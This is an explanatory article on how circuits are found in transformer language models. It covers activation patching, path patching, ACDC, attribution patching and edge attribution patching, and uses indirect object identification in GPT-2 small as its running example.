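# Attribution Methods in Circuit Finding for Transformer Models

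## Circuits, attribution scores and activation patching

Circuit finding is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms people can understand. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces a specific behaviour, such as picking the right name at the end of a sentence. Most automated methods for finding circuits in transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, give every part of the model an attribution score, which estimates how much that part matters to a prediction. They then keep the highest-scoring parts.

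### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer takes it as input and adds its own output back, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits.

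Layers contain attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the query vector at its own position with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head copies of the value vector at the key's position. MLPs are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads of one layer, which textbooks tend to present as a single block, can be treated as working alone and adding their own results to the residual stream, without changing the arithmetic. Because outputs are added, even layers that are far apart are linked. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight", which describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up.

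Circuit researchers represent this picture as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. Edges run from every node to all the nodes downstream, since a component can take input from any earlier one. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that has been the focus of most circuit work, has only 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, but its graph has 32,491 edges. Of these, 31,320 run into the heads, because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Another 1,014 run into the MLPs and 157 into the logits. Other studies use finer graphs, with neurons as nodes or a separate node for every token position, or coarser ones, with whole layers as nodes.

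A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the logits and carries out the behaviour being studied. Hanna and colleagues add that it should be the smallest such subgraph.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to produce the recipient's name, which it can do by choosing whichever of the two names appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

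Experiments on the task need a second prompt for comparison. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* takes the sentence above as the clean prompt and changes one word to get the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". The behaviour is measured by a single number, the task metric. Here it is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

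Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small solves the task. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
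| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to and so lower its logit |
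| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Do the copying when the regular Name Mover Heads are out of action |

They found these heads by working backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly influence the logit difference, then for heads that influence those, and so on. At each step they also checked what the heads do. The three Name Mover Heads, for instance, passed a copying test on more than 95% of samples, while an average head passes on fewer than 20%. The signal from the S-Inhibition Heads has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence, and position had more than twice the effect on the logit difference.

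Wang and colleagues were surprised to find Backup Name Mover Heads. When they disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because these backup heads took over the copying. The analysis is incomplete because it covers only attention heads. It leaves all the MLPs running, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

IOI has remained a standard test case. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small, gives practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the sentence varies along known dimensions, and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

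### Attribution and its three kinds

Attributing an output means dividing up the responsibility for it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution as a function that takes one output of a model and assigns a score to each item in a set. Attribution methods differ in what that set contains.

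Feature attribution scores the parts of the input. One early method covers a patch of an image with a grey square and measures how much the prediction changes. For text, the scores would show how much "store" or the second "John" contributed to the prediction "Mary". Data attribution scores training examples. The most direct way is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes, which takes a lot of compute. Component attribution scores the model's internal parts, such as heads, MLPs and neurons. Zhang and colleagues point out that all three rely on the same few techniques: perturbing something and observing the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation.

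Circuit finding needs component attribution because scores for heads and edges can identify a subgraph. A score for the word "John" shows that the word matters, but not which heads process it. From here on, "attribution score" means a score for a component or an edge.

### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a component is to replace its output and see what happens. An activation is the output that a component produces on a given prompt, and activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the method out as three runs. For the IOI pair they go as follows:

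1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("John gave") and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("Mary gave") and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, say one attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. All later layers recompute with the new value.

If the logit difference moves back towards its clean value in the third run, the head carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each head in turn gives every head a score.

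The score is the component's indirect effect. With m for the task metric, x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one and A for the component, it is

indirect effect of A = m(x′, with A set to its value on x) − m(x′)

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting a cause's effect into the parts carried by different routes. Here the change of prompt is the cause, the logit difference is the outcome, and the component is a mediator. Zhang and Nanda divide the indirect effect by the whole gap between the two prompts' logit differences, m(x) − m(x′), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises it from −3 to −1.5. That head's indirect effect is 1.5, a quarter of the gap.

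Nanda applied the procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, it had an effect only at the position of the third name, the one word that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads are, the effect jumped directly to the last token. Nanda adds that the experiment shows how the information about who gives the bag moves between positions, but not what the model computes from it.

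Other names for activation patching, or for particular variants of it, include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. It is still widely used, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calls it a central tool of mechanistic interpretability.

### The two directions of patching

The steps above copy clean activations into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

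Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising can give different answers, using logic gates as examples. In an AND gate, component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising either one alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, C needs only one of the two signals. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does no damage because B still supplies its signal. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that needs the output of an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and the Name Mover Heads with their backups resemble an OR gate.

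Denoising can also miss earlier components. An activation patched in from the clean run was computed from clean inputs, so restoring one late component can be enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the hypothetical example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, while noising also identifies the head and the word embeddings.

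### What replaces a removed component

Researchers ablate, or remove, a component by replacing its output with another value. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output. This is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation. They chose mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes information that varies across the sentences and keeps information they share. Ordinary IOI sentences all contain one name that occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved this repetition, which the circuit depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore used reference sentences with three different names each.

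Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that this gives different results from swapping in a different real word. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak importance of certain MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On IOI, noise made one of the Duplicate Token Heads appear to hurt the task, although it helps. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur with normal text, and they recommend word swaps. Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, takes the replacement value from a run on another real prompt, so each individual activation has a value that the model does produce.

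The replacement value is one of several settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including how fine the graph is, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and which token positions to include. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same choices.

### Path patching and edges

Patching a head changes the input of every component that reads from it, directly or through other components. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a large effect alone which later component used the change. Zhang and Nanda found that patching whole heads recovers only part of the circuit described by Wang and colleagues and misses some of its Name Mover Heads.

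Edge patching is a narrower intervention that changes a single edge between two nodes. Because the residual stream is additive, a node's input is a sum, so an experimenter can replace just head A's contribution to the input of head B while every other component still receives A's original output.

Wang and colleagues introduced a close relative, path patching, which counts a route as direct if it passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through MLPs. To measure how an S-Inhibition Head affects the queries of the Name Mover Heads, they proceeded like this:

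1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the S-Inhibition Head set to its value from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original values, let the MLPs recompute, and save the queries that the Name Mover Heads would now form.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing nothing except those queries, and let everything after them recompute.
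4. Measure how far the logit difference has dropped.

Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 caused a clear drop, and these were named the S-Inhibition Heads. After the patch, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the subject's name and less to the right answer.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under whole-component patching. Head A may influence the output only through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths from input to output and showed that it measures what the causal literature calls a path-specific effect. The number of complete paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so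 automated methods mostly score edges instead.

### How the prompts and the metric fix the question

Patching finds the components that respond to the difference between two prompts, but it doesn't find the ones that respond to what the prompts share. For example, the next word in both of Nanda's IOI prompts should be a name, so patching between them can't show how GPT-2 small predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

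Small changes to the corrupted prompt change which components patching finds. In the pair above, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and its position in the first clause changes from second to first, so patching finds components that track either the name or its position. If the corrupted prompt is instead "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", the answer is still "John", but the right name is second in both prompts, so patching no longer finds components that track only position. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". No name then occurs twice, so patching also finds components that detect repetition. Mueller and colleagues note that a random replacement name changes the task, since the model must then prefer the right name to a random one.

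The choice of metric also narrows the question. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference, so general machinery for producing names doesn't affect this metric, though it would affect the probability of "Mary". Probability also responds unevenly to changes in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda found that using probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Both papers recommend the logit difference, though Heimersheim and Nanda caution that it can rise merely because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit.

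### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual test of a proposed circuit is to replace the values on all edges outside it. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, but give those edges their values from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's own edges carry the values computed in the current run. If the circuit contains what the task requires, the model should still favour "Mary" about as strongly as before.

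Faithfulness expresses the result as a number. Let m(C) be the task metric when only the circuit C is intact, m(M) the metric of the full model M, and m(∅) the metric when every edge is ablated. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this metric, and 0 means it does no better than no circuit. Values above 1 can occur when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the difference between the model's and the circuit's values on the metric. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it retained 87%.

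They also proposed completeness and minimality as criteria. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike when the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if each of its components substantially affects performance on the task, at least when certain others are removed.

### The argument for building circuits on attribution

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) described the procedure shared by studies like the IOI one. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how fine-grained the graph should be. They then patch repeatedly, discarding every node and edge the behaviour doesn't need. Patching is the laborious stage, because GPT-2 small alone has more than 32,000 edges and each test requires a run of the model. Attribution methods shorten this stage by scoring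 every edge, usually from gradients, and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

The claim behind this shortcut is that a ranking of separate parts can lead to the mechanism by which a model produces a behaviour. It depends on five premises:

1. **A small subgraph produces the behaviour.** Most of the model can be ablated on the task in question with little loss, so there is a circuit to find.
2. **A part matters as far as replacing it changes the output.** The indirect effect of a component or edge is therefore the right quantity to rank by.
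3. **Gradients estimate that change well enough.** A few passes through the model can then stand in for thousands of separate patching runs.
4. **Parts that score high singly make a good circuit together.** A method can score each edge with the rest of the model intact and assemble the circuit from the best of them.
5. **A circuit that reproduces the behaviour shows the mechanism.** If faithfulness is high, what researchers learn by studying the circuit is also true of how the full model does the task.

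## Why circuit finders estimate importance with gradients

### The size of the search

Every edge in a model's graph is either in a circuit or out of it, so a graph with n edges contains 2ⁿ subgraphs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so its number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits. Nobody can test them all to find the smallest faithful one, so most circuit finders rank the edges instead.

Patching each edge once would give such a ranking with n tests instead of 2ⁿ, but even n can be too many. Hanna and colleagues point out that patching every edge takes longer as models grow, because a larger model has more edges and each run is slower. Finer graphs need even more tests. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat every neuron at every token position as a node in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. A prompt of 1,024 tokens then has 2.7 billion nodes, and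 all of them have to be patched again for every pair of prompts in the dataset.

### How hard the problem is in theory

An algorithm might find the best circuit without trying every subgraph. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a fast algorithm for this can exist in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They worked with MLPs and treated single neurons as the units. Their basic problem is to take a network, an input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that, when run alone, produces the network's output on that input.

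They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists believe none exists. A version modelled on activation patching is also NP-complete. In that version, the circuit's neurons take their activations from one input, the remaining neurons take theirs from other inputs, and the network must still produce the first input's output.

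Both results assume that the circuit only has to match the network on a known, finite set of inputs. If it must match on every possible input, the basic problem moves up to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because it could fail on a single overlooked input.

The basic problem stays hard even for shallow networks and for small circuits. Unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally.

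These are worst-case results, so trained networks may still have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They also argue that the results matter for transformers, which contain MLPs, at least when the search goes down to single neurons. An NP-complete problem can still be translated into the satisfiability problem of logic, for which good solvers exist, but this does not work for the version that covers all inputs.

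Some weaker goals are within reach. Adolfi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a faithful circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of superfluous neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place this at the bottom of a scale with four levels. Their toy model has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

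- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1
- v₆ always outputs 0

The model combines all six outputs by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the result is always x₂.

| Level | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some node whose removal breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
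| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The second row shows why testing nodes one at a time can mislead. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, every node looks indispensable when tested alone, yet v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel each other out. In the third row, the circuit of v₂ and v₄ contains nothing superfluous, but it computes x₂ by a different route from v₁ and is twice as large.

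A common strategy starts from the whole graph and tries removing each component once, keeping each removal that leaves the circuit faithful. This greedy pass needs one test per component, but Hadad and colleagues show that it guarantees only quasi-minimality. Repeating the pass until no single removal is possible gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest faithful subgraph, which corresponds to the last row of the table. None of these procedures is guaranteed to find it.

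### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

The best-known greedy pass for transformers is Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues designed to automate the patching that researchers had been doing by hand. It usually measures damage by the KL divergence, a number that describes how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical. It works as follows:

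1. Run the model on the clean prompts and record its predictions. Run it on the corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Start with the complete graph, with the nodes ordered from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first node and one of the edges that enter it. Run the model on the clean prompts with corrupted values on this edge and on every edge removed so far.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the full model. If removing the edge has increased the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
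5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

The edges that remain at the end are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller one.

Each test in step 3 takes one forward pass, which is a run of the model from input to output, over the whole set of prompts. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges (slightly more than Hanna and colleagues' version), so a complete search needs up to 32,923 forward passes on top of the two in step 1. One IOI search with 50 prompts took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, using a coarser graph that didn't separate a head's queries, keys and values. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. GPT-2 small is very small by today's standards, and each new behaviour, set of prompts or threshold requires another search.

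ACDC did find sensible circuits. On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit other researchers had found by hand. In one IOI search it recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It found the Negative Name Mover Heads only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 edges and also included heads that the manual analysis had not listed.

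ACDC tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals, so the outcome can also depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues found on one task. Adolfi and colleagues add that ACDC runs in polynomial time and so is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are often interesting but seldom minimal.

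### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda developed while working at Anthropic, estimates the effect of a patch without performing it. Two prompts that differ in one detail should produce similar activations, and almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small change. If the activations are similar enough, the slope at the starting point is enough to predict the patch's effect.

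As before, x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and m the task metric. Let a be the activation of component A on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Let f(z) be the metric when the model runs on x′ with A's activation set to z. Setting it to a′ changes nothing, so f(a′) = m(x′). Patching sets it to a, so the indirect effect of A is f(a) − f(a′).

A Taylor expansion expresses the value of a function at one point through its value and derivatives at another:

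f(a) = f(a′) + (a − a′) · ∇f(a′) + terms in higher powers of (a − a′)

Dropping the higher terms leaves the attribution score:

indirect effect of A ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂A, with the gradient taken on x′

The score is the dot product of two vectors: the new activation minus the old one, and the gradient of the metric. An activation is usually a vector with hundreds of entries. The gradient has one entry for each of them, equal to the change in the metric per unit of change in that entry. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

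The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch, because the change starts from that run's activations. The formula above patches clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising), so it uses the corrupted run's gradient. Noising uses the clean run's gradient, and the difference becomes a′ − a. The two directions can give scores of different sizes because the gradient can differ between the two runs.

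A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two components have activations a and b, each a single number, and that the metric is

m = 3·max(0, a − 1) + 2b

On the corrupted prompt, a = 0 and b = 0.5, so m = 0 + 1 = 1. On the clean prompt, a = 2 and b = 1.5, so m = 3 + 3 = 6. Patching the clean value of b into the corrupted run, with a still at 0, raises m from 1 to 3, so the indirect effect of b is exactly 2. The gradient of m with respect to b is 2 and b changes by 1, so the estimated effect is 1 × 2 = 2. The two agree because m is linear in b, so the estimate omits no higher-order terms. The slope of m with respect to a changes at a = 1, which lies between a's corrupted and clean values. The next section works through that case.

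The formula predates its use on language models. Kramár and colleagues trace it to work by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017. Hanna and colleagues note that it is essentially the same as "gradient × input" with a baseline, a method for scoring input tokens that uses the change in a token's embedding instead of the change in an activation. Researchers could therefore borrow ideas for circuit finding directly from feature attribution, including integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

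### Three passes for all the scores

Where activation patching needs a separate run for each component, attribution patching needs three passes through the model in total:

1. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives the clean activation of every component.
2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every corrupted activation.
3. A backward pass from the metric gives the gradient for every component.

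The third step uses backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. It starts from the metric and works back towards the input, using the chain rule to compute each layer's gradients from those of the layers after it. A single backward pass therefore covers every layer. Attribution patching keeps the model's weights fixed and stores the gradients for the activations, instead of the gradients for the weights that training needs.

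One backward pass is enough because all the hypothetical patches start from the same unchanged corrupted run. Each gradient gives the effect of slightly changing one activation while the prompt and weights stay fixed. After the three passes, computing each score takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold speedup.

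Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair because researchers can patch more efficiently. They could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. For GPT-2 XL, the first stage takes 1,200 runs, which would reduce the advantage to about 300-fold before counting the second stage. The advantage grows again for finer questions, such as how much it matters that a particular head attends from one particular token to another. GPT-2 XL has about six million such attention weights on the same prompt, and the same three passes give a score for all of them.

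Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching clearly outperformed all the other shortcuts they tested, including patching groups of nodes at once. They compared the methods by counting how many forward passes each needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects.

### Which scores can be added together

Attribution scores within a layer add up. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, an MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. The heads' scores add up because the change in the layer's output is the sum of the changes in the heads' outputs, and each change is multiplied by the same gradient.

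A linear estimate has no terms for interactions between components, so it treats the effect of patching several at once as the sum of their separate effects. This may not hold for the model. If two heads in a layer can substitute for each other, patching both can have an effect far from that sum. Nanda considers the linear estimate badly suited to studying how several components combine, and recommends patching them together instead.

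Scores from different layers don't sum to the total change in the metric, even when the model is linear. Suppose an early head A outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. A later head B copies A's output, and the metric equals B's output. Patching A raises the metric by 1, and so does patching B. Both scores are correct, but they sum to 2, while the metric differs by only 1 between the two prompts. The sum counts the same signal twice, once when it leaves A and again when it leaves B.

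A head's score can't be read as its share of the output. Two heads with high scores may be stages of one pathway or belong to separate pathways, and node scores alone don't distinguish these cases.

### Scoring edges

Edge scores show which components pass signals to which. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so patching edges one by one takes more compute than patching nodes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the edge scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda described the formula, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned it into a circuit-finding method.

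Consider an edge from an earlier node u to a later node v. Because the input of v is a sum, a change in u's contribution changes it by the same vector. The gradient for the edge is therefore simply the gradient for the input of v, whichever node u is. For noising, the direction Syed and colleagues used, the score is

score of u → v = (output of u on x′ − output of u on x) · ∂m/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken on x

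A node score uses the gradient at the component's output, which covers every path from there to the logits. An edge score uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component v, so it covers only the paths that go directly into v first.

GPT-2 small has 157 senders, made up of 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding. It has 445 receiving inputs, with three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits. The method needs 157 differences and 445 gradients at each token position, and multiplying them together gives the scores of all 32,491 edges. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before a component reads it, so the input is not strictly a sum. Nanda handles this by treating the scaling factor as a constant.

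The scores of the edges into a node add up to the node's total score if the embedding counts as a sender, which lets researchers trace importance backwards. Nanda did this on IOI and found that only a few of the possible connections between heads had large scores. One S-Inhibition Head, for example, got most of its input from two Induction Heads and a Duplicate Token Head, and acted on the queries of the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had found the same arrangement by path patching. Nanda also found an unexpected connection from a Name Mover Head to the queries of later heads, notably the Negative Name Mover Heads, and suspected that it was part of the backup mechanism.

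To get a circuit from the scores, Syed and colleagues took the absolute value of each edge's score, averaged it over many pairs of prompts, and kept the k edges with the highest averages. Because they used absolute values, edges that work against the right answer can enter the circuit, and the scores of an edge that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others don't cancel out.

EAP can't use the KL divergence that ACDC relies on. The divergence between the model and itself is 0, which is its minimum, so every gradient there is zero and every edge would get the same score. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

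### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP against ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and Docstring in a four-layer model without MLPs. In Docstring, the model has to supply the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. In Conmy and colleagues' versions, the manual circuits have 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than and 37 for Docstring.

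The comparison treated circuit finding as classifying edges as inside or outside the manual circuit. A looser cut-off keeps more of the circuit's edges but also more of the others. An ROC curve plots the share of circuit edges kept against the share of other edges kept, over all cut-offs. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

Conmy and colleagues had already reported AUCs for ACDC on these tasks. They had also tested an older method for pruning networks, Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP). Once they adapted HISP to corrupted prompts, its formula matched the one for attribution patching on nodes, apart from the absolute value.

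| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with task metric | HISP with task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

ACDC did well with the KL divergence but worse than chance on Greater-Than with the task metric. With that metric, ranking nodes by gradients (HISP) beat ACDC on two of the three tasks. The HISP figures deserve some caution, though. Conmy and colleagues report identical figures for a version that replaces activations with zeros, which is odd because the score depends on the replacement value.

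EAP, which ranks edges, had a larger AUC than either version of ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with the KL divergence did better on Docstring. The word "outperforms" in the paper's title refers to EAP's higher average over the three tasks. The AUCs were measured against circuits that people had drawn, and Conmy and colleagues had warned that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

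The difference in compute is less open to dispute, although the 2023 paper overstated it. ACDC makes about one forward pass per edge, so the number of passes grows with the number of nodes at a rate closer to quadratic than to the exponential rate the paper claimed. The published version, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), omits the claim.

Syed and colleagues then checked whether EAP did well because its estimates were accurate, and found that they weren't. On Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone doesn't show that, because points this widely scattered give a slope below 1 even if the estimates are the right size overall. Together,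 the slope and R² imply that the estimates and the true effects were spread over about the same range, so EAP's errors came more from often misjudging individual edges than from overestimating edges in general.

For the edge with the highest estimate, Syed and colleagues moved the activation in small steps from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the metric along the way. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off. The gradient at the start reflects only the steep part, so the estimate was too high. Two other edges with the same problem both began at the embeddings. A mixture of two words' embeddings corresponds to no real word, and they suspect that the model responds unusually to such inputs.

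They called it surprising that EAP, which only approximates patching, beat ACDC, which really patches. This may be partly because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the edges, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and still put an edge on the right side of the cut-off. On IOI, edges inside and outside the manual circuit had very different scores. The standard deviation was 0.14 for circuit edges and 0.008 for the others, and only six of the others had scores beyond ±0.25. ACDC also removes edges in sequence, so an early mistake affects all later decisions, whereas EAP scores every edge with the rest of the model intact.

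On Docstring, Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods, using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The resulting circuit matched the manual one better than EAP's alone did, and they recommended this approach for future work. Later methods have mostly changed how the gradient is computed and kept the rest of the procedure. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats EAP-IG, the variant with integrated gradients, as the state of the art among intervention-based methods.

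### Hypotheses for stricter tests

Nanda describes attribution patching as an exploratory technique for generating hypotheses about a circuit and narrowing down the possibilities, not as a replacement for activation patching. He says researchers should then test the hypotheses more strictly. They can use causal scrubbing, which replaces everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behaviour persists. A simpler option is to apply activation patching to the highest-scoring components.

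Kramár and colleagues go down the list of nodes from the highest absolute estimated score, patching each one and recording its true effect. Since researchers usually want only a few top nodes, this takes far less compute than patching every node. Errors in the scores near the top of the list do little harm, because patching replaces those scores with measured effects.

When the scores are used this way, Nanda argues, false negatives (important components with low scores) are much worse than false positives (unimportant components with high scores). A researcher can rule out a false positive with one extra forward pass. A false negative is never tested with real patching, so nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. The only sure way to find it is to patch every lower-ranked component, which requires the computation that attribution patching was meant to avoid.

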